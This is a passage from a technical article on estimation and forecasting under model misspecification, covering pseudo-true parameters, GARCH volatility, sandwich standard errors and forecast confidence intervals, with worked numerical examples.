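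This extra spread arises when something unobserved varies from night to night. In an example from Gourieroux, Monfort and Renault's survey, counts are Poisson with mean $\exp(x'\theta+v)$, where $v$ is unobserved, independent of $x$, and scaled so that $e^v$ has mean 1. The mean given $x$ is then $\exp(x'\theta)$, and a Poisson fit that ignores $v$ recovers θ. If $e^v$ has a gamma distribution with variance 0.5, counts with mean 2 have exactly the distribution in the table. In a companion paper on Poisson models, also titled *Pseudo Maximum Likelihood Methods*, Monfort, Trognon and Gourieroux (1984) showed that the forecaster need not specify the distribution of such disturbances. Independence is essential because if $v$ tends to be high when $x$ is high, the average of $e^v$ changes with $x$, the assumed mean function is wrong, and the theorem no longer applies.

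*Observation-driven models for discrete-valued time series* (Armillotta, Luati and Lupparelli, 2022) establishes consistency for a general class of models in which each count depends on the past, and applies them to data on the spread of an infection.

### Keeping the variance model away from the mean

The Poisson likelihood equates the variance with the mean, and the mean forecast survives. The same assumption in a normal likelihood ruins it. Suppose the forecaster fits a normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance $m$ to the emergency calls. The expected log-likelihood is, up to a constant,

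$$-\tfrac12\log m - \frac{4+(2-m)^2}{2m},$$

and its maximum solves $m^2+m-8=0$. The mean forecast converges to 2.37 instead of 2. A higher $m$ also gives the model a larger variance, which fits the spread of the data better. In terms of the theorem, the log density now contains $y^2/(2m)$, so it is no longer linear in $y$.

Armillotta and Gorgi (2024), in *Pseudo-variance quasi-maximum likelihood estimation of semi-parametric time series models*, avoid the problem by giving the variance its own parameters. Their likelihood is normal with mean $\lambda_t(\psi)$ and a "pseudo-variance" $\nu_t^*(\gamma)$, which may be wrong. The score for the mean parameters is

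$$\frac{y_t-\lambda_t(\psi)}{\nu_t^*(\gamma)}\,\frac{\partial\lambda_t(\psi)}{\partial\psi}.$$

Both $\nu_t^*$ and the derivative depend only on the past, so at the true ψ the expectation is zero for any γ. The estimate of ψ converges to the true value, while the estimate of γ converges to a pseudo-true value. A good variance model is still useful, because it gives less weight to noisy observations and makes the estimated mean more precise.

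Letting the mean and variance share parameters can improve precision further. In one of Armillotta and Gorgi's examples, some of last period's $y_{t-1}$ cases remain and new cases arrive, so $\lambda_t = a y_{t-1}+\omega_1$ and $\nu_t^* = b y_{t-1}+\omega_2$. If each case remains independently with probability $a$, then $b=a(1-a)$, and if arrivals are Poisson, then $\omega_2=\omega_1$. Imposing these equations leaves fewer parameters to estimate. The mean estimates remain consistent if the equations hold between the true mean parameters and the pseudo-true variance parameters, which is a weaker requirement than a correct variance model. A false equation can bias the mean estimates, as it did in the emergency-call example. Armillotta and Gorgi provide a test of the equations that does not assume the variance model is right.

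### Volatility forecasts

For financial returns, the feature of interest is often the variance. The most common model is GARCH(1,1), short for generalised autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity, in which

$$y_t=\sigma_t z_t, \qquad \sigma_t^2=\omega+\alpha y_{t-1}^2+\beta\sigma_{t-1}^2,$$

and the errors $z_t$ have mean zero and variance one. Forecasters often fit it with a normal likelihood, although the errors typically have heavier tails than a normal distribution.

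Up to a constant, the normal log-likelihood of one return is $-\tfrac12(\log\sigma_t^2 + y_t^2/\sigma_t^2)$. This is half the log-likelihood of an exponential distribution for the squared return, with mean $\sigma_t^2$. The exponential belongs to the linear exponential family, and $\sigma_t^2$ is the conditional mean of $y_t^2$. So if the variance equation is right, its estimated parameters converge to the true ones even if the errors are not normal. *Elicitability and backtesting* (2016) cites a more general result by Bollerslev and Wooldridge for models with correct equations for both the mean and the variance.

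The same reasoning applies to volatility measures calculated from intraday prices. Scaffidi Domianello (2026), in *Estimation and Inference for Multiplicative Error Models via Analytical Derivatives*, models such a measure as its conditional mean times a positive random error and uses a gamma likelihood. This likelihood implies that the variance is proportional to the squared mean. If that is false, the estimates of the mean equation are still consistent, and only their usual standard errors are wrong.

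A correct variance does not guarantee correct quantiles. Banks forecast value at risk, the loss that a portfolio will exceed with a given small probability. If the mean return is zero, value at risk is $\sigma_t$ times a quantile of the error distribution. A bank that uses normal quantiles with the correct $\sigma_t$ can therefore get value at risk wrong if the errors follow a Student's $t$ distribution with five degrees of freedom, rescaled to variance one.

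| Intended probability of a larger loss | Normal multiple of $\sigma_t$ | Correct multiple | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.64 | 1.56 | 4.4% |
| 1% | 2.33 | 2.61 | 1.5% |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 4.57 | 0.52% |

Losses exceed the forecast slightly less often than intended at the 5% level, but five times as often as intended at the 0.1% level. A common remedy is to divide each past return by its estimated $\sigma_t$ and take the quantile from these standardised residuals, or from a distribution fitted to them. This also assumes that the errors have the same distribution at all times.

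One might instead put a heavy-tailed distribution into the likelihood from the start. Qi, Xiu and Fan (2010), in *Non-Gaussian Quasi Maximum Likelihood Estimation of GARCH Models*, show that this generally makes the estimated volatility converge to the true volatility times a factor η, which maximises

$$E\big[-\log\eta+\log f(z/\eta)\big]$$

for the chosen error density $f$. For the normal density, η is always 1. For a Laplace density with variance one, $\eta=\sqrt2\,E|z|$, which is 1.13 if the errors are in fact normal. A daily volatility of 1% then appears as 1.13%. With independent, identically distributed errors, the factor is the same every day, so the model still gets the relative movements of volatility right.

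Qi and colleagues estimate η from the residuals of a normal fit, then refit with the heavy-tailed likelihood and the correction. They refit because estimates from the normal likelihood can be very imprecise when tails are heavy, and may not even be asymptotically normal if the errors have an infinite fourth moment.

### Right about today, wrong about next month

All these volatility results assume a correct variance equation. Nelson and Foster (1992), in *Filtering and Forecasting With Misspecified ARCH Models II*, study ARCH models, the wider class that includes GARCH, when that equation is misspecified. They distinguish filtering, which means estimating the current unobserved variance, from forecasting its future path.

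Filtering, or estimating the current variance from past returns, is easy when observations are frequent. The variance hardly changes over a short window, while the number of returns in the window grows as the interval between them shrinks. A weighted average of recent squared returns therefore estimates the current variance well under many different models. Forecasts also depend on how the variance will evolve. Suppose today's variance is 4 and its long-run average is 1 in two models, but the gap shrinks by 10% a day in the first and by 1% a day in the second. Their forecasts of the variance ten days ahead are 2.05 and 3.71.

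For a model to succeed at both tasks, Nelson and Foster require it to have the right functional form for the conditional means, variances and covariances of the changes in all state variables, including the price and the unobserved variance. The technical conditions for filtering must also hold. The model's forecast distributions then converge to the true ones as the time between observations goes to zero. The shape of the individual shocks does not matter in the limit because the limiting process is a diffusion, a continuous random path whose distribution is determined by these moments.

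In their main example, the log of the variance returns gradually to a long-run level and receives random shocks of its own. These have standard deviation Λ per unit of time and correlation ρ with the shocks to the price. The forecaster uses EGARCH, a model of the log variance with no separate shocks. Each standardised return $z$ instead changes the log variance by an amount proportional to

$$g(z)=\delta z+\gamma\big(|z|-\sqrt{2/\pi}\big).$$

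EGARCH is wrong here, since it makes the variance an exact function of past returns and a starting value. It nevertheless forecasts correctly in the limit if it has the right long-run level and speed of return and if

$$\delta=\rho\Lambda, \qquad \delta^2+\gamma^2(1-2/\pi)=\Lambda^2.$$

With Λ = 1 and ρ = −0.6, this means δ = −0.6 and γ = 1.33. Any positive γ is enough for filtering. GARCH(1,1) can also filter this process well, but its forecasts approach those of a different diffusion.

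Nelson and Foster choose the parameters, but forecasters have to estimate them. Jensen and Lange (2009), in *On IGARCH and convergence of the QMLE for misspecified GARCH models*, examine GARCH(1,1) estimates when volatility follows a continuous path that is independent of the return shocks. As observations over a fixed period become more frequent, the estimate of α goes to zero and the estimate of β goes to one. They find the same pattern in the euro–dollar exchange rate from 1986 to 2007. Here, an estimated α + β close to one can result from fitting the wrong model, although it would normally suggest that shocks to volatility hardly fade.

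The result does not show how bad the forecasts are over a fixed horizon. Even in a correct model, the coefficients sum to nearly one at high frequency. If half of a volatility shock fades in 20 trading days, the share remaining is 0.966 after one day and 0.9996 after five minutes, with 78 five-minute intervals in a trading day. The loss of accuracy depends on how quickly the estimated sum approaches one, and Jensen and Lange leave the exact rates of convergence to future research.

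### The test for a forecaster

Before using a model that is probably wrong, a forecaster should check whether it correctly specifies the feature being forecast. If the emergency station pays a fixed amount per call, its expected cost depends only on the mean, and the Poisson forecast is right. If it pays only for calls beyond the fifth each night, its expected cost depends on the upper tail. The true expected number of such calls is 0.14 per night, compared with 0.02 under the Poisson model, so a budget based on that model would be too small by a factor of six.

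The definition of the feature also includes the information the forecast is conditioned on. In the running example, an AR(1) fitted to a moving average, $y_t$ and $y_{t-1}$ are jointly normal. The AR(1) with φ = 0.4 and error variance 1.05 therefore has the correct distribution for $y_t$ given $y_{t-1}$ alone, but the wrong mean given the whole past. If the latest observation is 2, the AR(1) forecast is 0.8, but the best forecast is 0.75 if the shock one period before that observation was 1, and 1.25 if it was −1.

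Past data can reveal such an error. If the conditional mean is right, the forecast errors are uncorrelated with every function of the past. In the running example, the error $y_t-0.4y_{t-1}$ is uncorrelated with $y_{t-1}$ but has a correlation of −0.17 with $y_{t-2}$. For a variance forecast, the squared error divided by the forecast variance should average one, whatever happened before. For a 1% quantile, outcomes should fall below the forecast 1% of the time, in calm periods as well as turbulent ones.

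## The large-sample distribution of the estimator

In large samples, the estimate from a misspecified model is usually normally distributed around the pseudo-true parameter, just as the estimate from a correct model is around the true one. However, most software computes default standard errors with a formula that assumes a correct model, so they can be too large or too small.

### Deriving the limit

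Write $s_t(\theta)$ for the score of observation $t$. Geyer (2013), in *5601 Notes*, derives the limit for one parameter and independent data, and the same steps work for a time series. At the maximum of the likelihood, the scores sum to zero. A Taylor expansion of that sum around $\theta^*$ gives

$$0=\sum_t s_t(\hat\theta)\approx\sum_t s_t(\theta^*)+(\hat\theta-\theta^*)\sum_t s_t'(\theta^*),$$

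and rearranging it gives

$$\sqrt n\,(\hat\theta-\theta^*)\approx\frac{\tfrac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_t s_t(\theta^*)}{-\tfrac1n\sum_t s_t'(\theta^*)} .$$

The expected log-likelihood is flat at its peak, so each score in the numerator has expectation zero at $\theta^*$. By the central limit theorem, the numerator approaches a normal distribution with mean zero and some variance $J$. The denominator is an average, and by the law of large numbers it converges to $H=-E[s_t'(\theta^*)]$, the curvature of the expected log-likelihood at its peak. The ratio therefore has variance $J/H^2$. With several parameters, $H$ and $J$ are matrices, and

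$$\sqrt n\,(\hat\theta-\theta^*)\to N\big(0,\;H^{-1}JH^{-1}\big).$$

Statisticians call this the sandwich covariance. In Geyer's description, $J$ is a piece of ham between two pieces of bread.

The argument requires $\theta^*$ to lie in the interior of the parameter set, $H$ to be invertible, and the scores to have finite variance and dependence that fades quickly. The limit is not normal for trending series and in some other cases, as "Breaks, trends and other cases in which the usual theory fails" explains. Geyer also points out that the theorem does not show whether the approximation is good at a particular sample size.

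Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, obtain the same limit when the log-likelihood of a single observation is not smooth but its expectation has a second-order expansion. For instance, the Laplace log-likelihood $-|y-m|$ has a kink at $y=m$, but its expectation has curvature $H=2g(m)$, where $g$ is the true density. The score is plus or minus one, so $J=1$. If the data are standard normal, $H=0.80$ and the estimated median has variance $1.57/n$.

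### Why H and J agree under a correct model

For any value of θ, the model's density integrates to one. Differentiating $\int f(x;\theta)\,dx=1$ once gives $\int s f\,dx=0$. Differentiating again gives

$$\int (s'+s^2)\,f\,dx=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad E_f[s^2]=-E_f[s'].$$

If the data come from $f$, the left side is $J$ and the right side is $H$, so the sandwich reduces to the usual formula, $H^{-1}$. If the data come from another density $g$, then $J$ and $H$ are expectations under $g$ and need not be equal.

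In the Poisson model for emergency calls, the usual formula gives half the correct variance. The counts have mean 2 and variance 4, and the score for the mean is $y/m-1$. At $m=2$ its variance is $J=4/4=1$, while $H=E[y]/m^2=0.5$. The sandwich is $J/H^2=1/0.25=4$, which is correct because the estimate is the sample mean, whose variance is $4/n$. The usual formula gives $1/H=2$. After 100 nights, the software therefore reports a standard error of 0.14 instead of 0.20, and a nominal 95% interval for the mean covers it about 83% of the time. White warned in 1982 that the standard tests are invalid under misspecification for the same reason. Here a likelihood ratio test at the 5% level would reject the true mean about 17% of the time.

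A wrong mean function also breaks the equality, even without noise. Suppose $y$ is exactly $x^2$, $x$ is uniform between 0 and 1, and the forecaster fits a straight line. The best slope is 1, but each sample of $x$ values produces a slightly different slope. With 100 observations, the estimated slope has a standard deviation of 0.032, while the usual formula gives 0.026. In *Models as Approximations I*, Buja, Brown and colleagues (2019) stress this source of variation because people mostly know the sandwich as a correction for errors whose variance changes with the predictors.

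They also show that the correction can raise or lower a standard error. They regress the number of homeless people in 505 Los Angeles census tracts on six tract characteristics. For the percentage of industrial property, the sandwich standard error is 1.84 times the usual one, which reduces the coefficient's $t$-value from 2.8 to 1.5. For median income, it is only 0.58 times the usual one. With a single predictor, the usual standard error is too small if large errors tend to occur at extreme values of the predictor, and too large if they tend to occur near its mean.

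In nonlinear regressions, a wrong mean changes $H$ as well. With a normal likelihood of variance one and mean function $m(x;\theta)$,

$$H=E\big[m'^2\big]-E\big[(y-m)\,m''\big],$$

where the primes are derivatives with respect to θ. The second term is zero if the mean is right, and also in linear models, where $m''=0$. Otherwise it stays in the covariance, as *The α-regression for compositional data* (2025) notes for models of shares that add up to one.

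### The information matrix test

White used the difference between $J$ and $H$ to test the model. *Specification tests for non-Gaussian ML estimators* (2021) describes this information matrix test as a comparison of some or all elements of the expected second-derivative matrix with the variance of the score. For one parameter, the forecaster averages $s_t^2+s_t'$ over all observations at the estimated value, then divides the average by the standard error it would have if the model were correct.

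In the Poisson case, the average is $(v-\bar y)/\bar y^2$, where $v$ is the sample variance and $\bar y$ the sample mean. The test therefore checks whether the variance equals the mean. Under the Poisson distribution its statistic is

$$\frac{\sqrt n\,(v-\bar y)}{\sqrt2\;\bar y},$$

which is approximately standard normal. For 100 nights with $\bar y=2$ and $v=4$ it is 7.1, a decisive rejection. The rejection means that the usual standard errors are unreliable. It does not mean that the mean forecast is wrong, since the Poisson estimate of the mean is consistent here.

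The same test can fail to detect a wrong model. In the running example, an AR(1) fitted to a moving average, the best-fitting model gives each pair $(y_{t-1},y_t)$ the right joint distribution. The quantity $s_t^2+s_t'$ depends only on that pair, so its average converges to zero, as it would under a correct model. The misspecification affects how the scores depend on one another over time, which the test does not measure.

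### Dependent data and the long-run variance

In a time series, $J$ is the variance of a normalised sum of dependent terms. If $\gamma_k$ is the covariance between scores $k$ periods apart, then

$$\operatorname{Var}\Big(\tfrac1{\sqrt n}\sum_t s_t\Big)=\gamma_0+2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\Big(1-\frac kn\Big)\gamma_k\;\to\;\gamma_0+2\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\gamma_k .$$

The limit is the long-run variance of the score. When the model has the right distribution for each observation given the whole past, the score has mean zero given the past. It is then uncorrelated with earlier scores, so the long-run variance reduces to $\gamma_0$. If the model omits part of the dynamics, its scores are generally serially correlated. Estima, a maker of econometric software, tells users that the simple average of squared scores is valid only when the scores have no serial correlation.

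For the running example, let $u_t=y_t-0.4y_{t-1}$ be the error of the best AR(1). The score for φ is $w_t=u_t\,y_{t-1}$, up to a constant factor that cancels in the sandwich. Its derivative is $-y_{t-1}^2$, so $H=1.25$. The shock variance is also a parameter, but we can treat φ alone because the off-diagonal elements of $H$ are zero. Since $u_t$ and $y_{t-1}$ are jointly normal and uncorrelated, they are independent, and the variance of $w_t$ is $1.05\times1.25=1.3125$.

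To find the covariance between neighbouring scores, we need the expectation of a product of four normal variables with mean zero. It equals the sum, over the three ways of pairing them, of the products of their covariances. One pairing contributes zero because $u_t$ is uncorrelated with $y_{t-1}$. The others give

$$\gamma_1=\underbrace{E[u_tu_{t-1}]}_{0.08}\,\underbrace{E[y_{t-1}y_{t-2}]}_{0.5}+\underbrace{E[u_ty_{t-2}]}_{-0.2}\,\underbrace{E[y_{t-1}u_{t-1}]}_{1.05}=-0.17 .$$

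At longer lags the covariances are zero. The long-run variance is therefore $1.3125-0.34=0.9725$.

| Formula | $n$ × variance of $\hat\varphi$ |
|---|---|
| Usual, error variance divided by the variance of $y$ | 1.05/1.25 = 0.84 |
| Sandwich without autocovariances | 1.3125/1.25² = 0.84 |
| Sandwich with the long-run variance | 0.9725/1.25² = 0.622 |

A classical formula for the asymptotic variance of the first sample autocorrelation of a first-order moving average, $1-3\rho^2+4\rho^4$, gives the same 0.622 at $\rho=0.4$. With 100 observations, the correct standard error is 0.079 and the usual one is 0.092. The nominal 95% interval based on the usual standard error is therefore too wide and covers $\varphi^*$ nearly 98% of the time.

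Ordinary standard errors can be too small for the same data if the forecaster instead treats the observations as independent normal draws and estimates only their mean. The score is then proportional to $y_t$ minus the mean, which has long-run variance $1.25+2(0.5)=2.25$. The usual formula gives 1.25, so the nominal 95% interval covers the mean only about 86% of the time.

### Estimating J

A natural idea is to add up all the sample autocovariances of the score. This always gives zero, because the sum equals the squared total of the scores divided by $n$, and the scores total zero at the estimate. Kernel estimators avoid the problem by giving less weight to longer lags. The common Newey–West estimator uses

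$$\hat J=\hat\gamma_0+2\sum_{k=1}^{L}\Big(1-\frac{k}{L+1}\Big)\hat\gamma_k ,$$

and these weights ensure that $\hat J$ is never negative. They also introduce a bias, because they shrink autocovariances that are not zero. In the running example, the large-sample value of the estimated variance depends on $L$ as follows.

| Longest lag $L$ | Weight on $\gamma_1$ | $n$ × variance of $\hat\varphi$ |
|---|---|---|
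| 0 | 0 | 0.840 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.731 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.666 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.644 |

A longer window reduces the bias but adds more autocovariances, each estimated with sampling error. In theory, $L$ grows more slowly than the sample size, so both the bias and the sampling error shrink as the sample grows. At a fixed sample size, no choice of $L$ eliminates both, and reasonable analysts may report different standard errors.

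Alternatively, the forecaster can use the moving block bootstrap, which draws overlapping blocks of consecutive observations at random, joins them into a series of the original length, re-estimates the parameter, and repeats this many times. The standard deviation of the estimates is the standard error. For an AR(1), each item in a block should be a pair $(y_{t-1},y_t)$, so that the joins do not create pairs that never occurred. Li, Qin and Li (2023), in *Assessing Estimation Uncertainty under Model Misspecification*, credit Sílvia Gonçalves and Halbert White with establishing the bootstrap's consistency for dynamic models and linear regressions. Blocks of length $b$ preserve a fraction $1-k/b$ of the pairs of scores that are $k$ periods apart, so choosing $b$ involves the same trade-off as choosing $L$. Simulating new series from the fitted AR(1) would give 0.84 again, because the simulated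 data would follow the wrong model.

With independent data, one can resample whole observations, each with its response and predictors. Buja and colleagues find that the resulting standard errors agree closely with the sandwich standard errors in the Los Angeles data. Li, Qin and Li object that this method overstates uncertainty when the predictor values are fixed by design. With the noise-free curve, for example, repeated samples with the same $x$ values would all produce the same slope. Li, Qin and Li instead resample residuals from observations with similar predictor values, which preserves the pattern of the misfit. In an autoregression, the predictors are past values of the series, so a forecaster can't treat them as fixed.

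Small samples are a problem for all these methods. Hoff and Wakefield (2018), in *Bayesian sandwich posteriors for pseudo-true parameters*, simulated regressions in which the standard deviation of the errors was proportional to the mean. Nominal 95% sandwich intervals covered the slope only about 65% of the time with 10 observations and about 93% with 500. They attribute the shortfall mainly to underestimation of $J$ and to treating the estimate as exact. Their simulated data were independent. With dependent data, the autocovariances must also be estimated, which generally makes inference harder.

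Imbens and Kolesar recommend that researchers routinely adjust the degrees of freedom, which widens the interval when the variance estimate is based on little information. Buja and colleagues add that sandwich standard errors are sensitive to heavy tails and can be inefficient if the model is correct. Even so, the sandwich did much better than the uncorrected model in Hoff and Wakefield's simulation with 500 observations, where the uncorrected intervals covered the slope only 68% of the time.

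### Other estimators

Little in the derivation is specific to likelihoods. Any estimator that maximises or minimises a smooth average has a first-order condition that can be expanded, and recent papers apply the same steps to other criteria.

Manafi Neyazi (2026), in *Generalized Covariance Estimator under Misspecification*, studies an estimator that makes the residuals of a time-series model as close to independent as possible. It minimises a measure of the autocovariances of the residuals and of chosen transformations of them, such as their squares. Econometricians use it for series with bubbles, whose models may include future as well as past values. Manafi Neyazi shows that when the model is wrong, the estimator converges to a pseudo-true value and is asymptotically normal with a sandwich covariance, but loses the efficiency it has under a correct model.

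The pseudo-true value depends on the criterion. In its simplest form, with one lag and no transformations, this estimator chooses φ to make neighbouring residuals uncorrelated. For the running example that means solving

$$0.5-1.25\varphi+0.5\varphi^2=0,$$

with solutions 0.5 and 2. A forecaster who requires a stationary autoregression gets 0.5, whereas maximum likelihood converges to 0.4. The second solution is the reciprocal of the first. Manafi Neyazi finds similar flips in misspecified models with leads and lags, and restores a unique answer by imposing stationarity. A standard error for one of these estimators says nothing about the distance between 0.4 and 0.5.

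*Robust estimation of polyserial correlation coefficients* (2025) estimates the correlation between a continuous variable and an ordered categorical variable, using a criterion that gives less weight to observations that are unlikely under the model. The estimator is also asymptotically normal under misspecification, and plugging in the estimated parameters gives a consistent estimate of its sandwich covariance. *Gaussian Boundary Inference in a Hypergeometric Heavy-Tailed Family* (2026) obtains a limiting distribution of the same form for an estimator that minimises the distance between the observed and modelled distribution functions. The middle term of its sandwich covariance comes from the sampling variation of the observed distribution function.

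### Freedman's objection

David Freedman doubted that the correction is worth much. He argued in *On the So-Called "Huber Sandwich Estimator" and "Robust Standard Errors"* (in Collier, Sekhon and Stark, eds., 2009) that if the model is nearly correct, the usual standard errors are nearly correct too, so there is little to gain. If the model is seriously wrong, the sandwich may get the variance right, but the parameters "are likely to be meaningless" except perhaps as descriptive statistics. The sandwich also ignores bias, which may be appreciable.

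The exponential model fitted to uniform lifetimes supports his argument. With a million observations, the sandwich estimator corrects the standard error of the estimated rate from 0.0010 to 0.0006, but the model still predicts impossible lifetimes.

Buja and colleagues reply that the parameters do have a meaning. They define the slopes of a regression as those of the best linear approximation to the data-generating process, a definition that applies to any joint distribution with finite variances. The sandwich then measures uncertainty about a well-defined quantity. This does not settle whether the quantity is relevant to a decision, which is the question Andrews and colleagues raise.

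Freedman's two cases also leave out models that are badly wrong about one feature and right about another, such as the Poisson model for the emergency calls. For that model, the sandwich raises the large-sample coverage of the interval for the mean from 83% to 95%. Such models are common enough in forecasting to justify the correction.

### Bayesian posteriors

A Bayesian combines a prior with the likelihood to obtain a posterior distribution for the parameters. In large samples the prior hardly matters, and the log-likelihood near its peak is approximately $-\tfrac12 nH(\theta-\hat\theta)^2$ plus a constant. The posterior is therefore approximately normal with mean $\hat\theta$ and variance $H^{-1}/n$. The variance of the score does not enter, because the calculation assumes that the model is correct.

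Kleijn and van der Vaart prove that, under their conditions, the posterior of a misspecified model concentrates at the pseudo-true parameter and approaches a normal distribution centred at the maximum likelihood estimate, with its spread determined by $H$ alone. A 95% credible interval, which contains 95% of the posterior probability, is therefore centred correctly but often has the wrong width.

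Their example is a normal model with variance one, fitted to data whose variance is $\sigma^2$. The 95% credible interval is the sample mean plus or minus $1.96/\sqrt n$, whatever $\sigma$ is, while the half-width required for 95% coverage is $1.96\,\sigma/\sqrt n$. The credible interval therefore covers the mean 67% of the time if $\sigma=2$ and more than 99.9% of the time if $\sigma=0.5$. In the Poisson and AR(1) examples, credible intervals have the same coverage as the ordinary confidence intervals, 83% and 98%.

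Müller (2013), in *Risk of Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models, and the Sandwich Covariance Matrix*, proposes replacing the posterior with a normal distribution centred at the maximum likelihood estimate, with the sandwich covariance matrix. He shows that this generally lowers the asymptotic risk (expected loss over repeated samples). The replacement matters when the best decision depends on the spread of the distribution. In large samples it does not change a point estimate under squared-error loss, because both distributions have the same centre.

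Suppose the emergency station sets a budget for its mean number of calls after 100 nights, and each unit of shortfall costs nine times as much as a unit of excess. The best budget is the 90th percentile of the posterior distribution of the mean, which is 0.18 above the estimate under the ordinary posterior and 0.26 above it under the sandwich posterior. Over repeated samples, the expected cost is 0.380 with the ordinary posterior and 0.351 with the sandwich posterior, so using the ordinary posterior costs the station about 8% more.

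Müller's posterior treats the sandwich covariance matrix as known. Hoff and Wakefield also average over uncertainty in $J$. In their simulation with 10 observations and no prior information about the slope, this raised coverage from 65% to 87% but made the intervals almost twice as wide. *Risk of Predictive Distributions and Bayesian Model Comparison of Misspecified Models* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies Müller's argument to predictive distributions.

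### Estimation error and misspecification error in the running forecast

The variance of $\hat\varphi$ also tells us how much estimation adds to the forecast error of the AR(1). ("Confidence intervals for a forecast from a misspecified model" carries the whole distribution over to the forecast.) The estimated forecast differs from the best AR(1) forecast by $(\hat\varphi-0.4)\,y_n$. In large samples the two factors are nearly independent, so the mean square of this difference is about

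$$\frac{0.622}{n}\times1.25=\frac{0.78}{n}.$$

The best AR(1) has an error variance of 1.05 and the best forecast from the whole past has an error variance of 1, so misspecification adds 0.05 at every sample size. Estimation adds the same amount at about 16 observations, although a large-sample approximation is rough there. With 100 observations, estimation adds 0.008, less than a sixth of the misspecification error, and with 1,000 it adds 0.0008.

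The cross term between the misspecification and estimation parts of the error adds about $0.27/n$ here, which brings the total loss in average forecast accuracy from estimation to $1.05/n$. The uncorrected variance gives the same figure, $0.84\times1.25/n$, because the negative autocovariance of the scores makes $\hat\varphi$ more precise but also produces the cross term, which exactly offsets the resulting gain in average accuracy.

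## Confidence intervals for a forecast from a misspecified model

A forecast is a function of the estimated parameters, so their sampling error carries over to it. If the model is misspecified, a confidence interval based on this error covers the forecast from the best-fitting member of the model family. It usually covers the true conditional mean or probability less often than intended, and in large samples almost never.

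### From the parameters to the forecast

Fix the latest observation and write $f(\theta)$ for the model's forecast at parameter value θ. If $f$ is smooth, it is nearly linear close to the pseudo-true parameter:

$$f(\hat\theta)\approx f(\theta^*)+g^\top(\hat\theta-\theta^*),$$

where $g$ is the vector of derivatives of $f$ at $\theta^*$. The estimator is approximately normal with the sandwich covariance $H^{-1}JH^{-1}/n$, and a linear function of normal variables is normal. Therefore

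$$\sqrt n\,\big(f(\hat\theta)-f(\theta^*)\big)\to N(0,v),\qquad v=g^\top H^{-1}JH^{-1}g .$$

Statisticians call this the delta method. It gives the 95% interval $f(\hat\theta)\pm1.96\sqrt{\hat v/n}$, where $\hat v$ is an estimate of $v$.

In the running example, an AR(1) fitted to a moving average, the forecast is $\varphi y_n$ and its derivative with respect to $\varphi$ is $y_n$, so $v=0.622\,y_n^2$. With 100 observations and a latest value of 2, the standard error of the forecast is 0.158. If the estimate of $\varphi$ is 0.4, the interval is 0.8 ± 0.31. With a latest value of 0.5, the standard error is only 0.039, because an error in $\varphi$ changes the forecast less when the latest value is near the mean of the series.

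The same formula works for probabilities. Suppose the emergency station fits a Poisson distribution to counts with mean 2 and variance 4, and forecasts the probability of more than five calls. If the sample mean is 2, the forecast is 0.017. Its derivative with respect to the Poisson mean is the probability of exactly five calls, 0.036. After 100 nights the sandwich standard error of the mean is 0.20, so the standard error of the forecast is 0.0072 and the interval runs from 0.002 to 0.031.

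The method requires a nonzero derivative. The Poisson probability of exactly two calls, for instance, is highest when the mean is 2, so its derivative there is zero. Any small error in the estimated mean, in either direction, lowers the estimated probability, so a symmetric normal interval is the wrong shape.

### Two targets

Write $m$ for the true conditional mean or probability and $B=f(\theta^*)-m$ for the bias of the best-fitting model. The delta-method interval is centred on an estimate of $f(\theta^*)$, and it contains $m$ if $f(\hat\theta)$ is within $1.96\sqrt{v/n}$ of $m$. Dividing the error $f(\hat\theta)-m$ by $\sqrt{v/n}$ gives a standard normal variable plus $\sqrt n\,B/\sqrt v$. The probability that the interval covers $m$ is therefore approximately

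$$\Phi\!\left(1.96-\frac{\sqrt n\,B}{\sqrt v}\right)-\Phi\!\left(-1.96-\frac{\sqrt n\,B}{\sqrt v}\right),$$

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If $B=0$, this is 0.95. Otherwise it tends to zero, because the bias stays fixed while the width of the interval shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$.

How fast this happens depends on the bias. In the running example with a latest value of 2, the best AR(1) forecast is 0.8. The true conditional mean is 0.75 if the preceding shock was 1, and 1.25 if it was −1.

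| Observations | Half-width | Coverage of 0.8 | Coverage if the true mean is 0.75 | Coverage if the true mean is 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.62 | 95% | 95% | 70% |
| 100 | 0.31 | 95% | 94% | 19% |
| 400 | 0.15 | 95% | 90% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 95% | 11% | 0% |

Coverage drops to about one half when the interval's half-width equals the bias, which happens at 47 observations for the larger bias and about 3,800 for the smaller one. For the emergency station, an interval based on 100 nights almost never covers the true probability of more than five calls, because that probability, 0.0625, is over six standard errors above the Poisson value.

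### Intervals for the probability of a chosen set

Faymonville, Jentsch and Paparoditis study both targets for count data, where they replace the prediction set with the probability of a set $S$ that the forecaster chooses:

$$P_{S,x}=P(X_{n+1}\in S\mid X_n=x).$$

The set, such as "no sales tomorrow", comes from the application. Faymonville (2025) explains in her dissertation, *Model Diagnostics and Inference for Count Time Series*, that this turns a prediction problem into the estimation of a parameter.

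They apply the method to two families of models. In the INAR(1), an integer-valued autoregression, each of the $x$ items in the current count survives to the next period with probability α, independently of the others, and a random number of new items arrives. If $G(k)$ is the probability of $k$ arrivals, then

$$P(X_{t+1}=j\mid X_t=x)=\sum_{k=0}^{\min(x,j)}\binom xk\alpha^k(1-\alpha)^{x-k}\,G(j-k).$$

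In the INARCH(1), the next count is Poisson with mean $\beta+\alpha x$, where $x$ is the latest count. This model and the INAR can have the same forecast mean but different forecast probabilities. Suppose $\alpha = 0.5$ and $x = 2$, with new arrivals in the INAR Poisson with mean 1, and $\beta = 1$ in the INARCH. Both forecast means are 2, but the probability of the set {1, 2} is 0.598 under the INAR and 0.541 under the INARCH. The INAR distribution is more concentrated because the number of survivors varies less than a Poisson count with the same mean.

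A forecaster can also do without either model and use the share of past occurrences of $x$ that a value in $S$ followed:

$$\hat P_{S,x}=\frac{\#\{t<n: X_t=x,\;X_{t+1}\in S\}}{\#\{t<n: X_t=x\}} .$$

This nonparametric estimate converges to the true probability if the next count depends on the past only through the latest count. But it uses little of the data. If counts are Poisson with mean 2, only about 27 of 100 observations equal 2, and the estimate for a latest count of 2 ignores the rest.

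The choice of method and the origin of the data give four combinations.

| Forecast | Data from the fitted family | Data from outside it |
|---|---|---|
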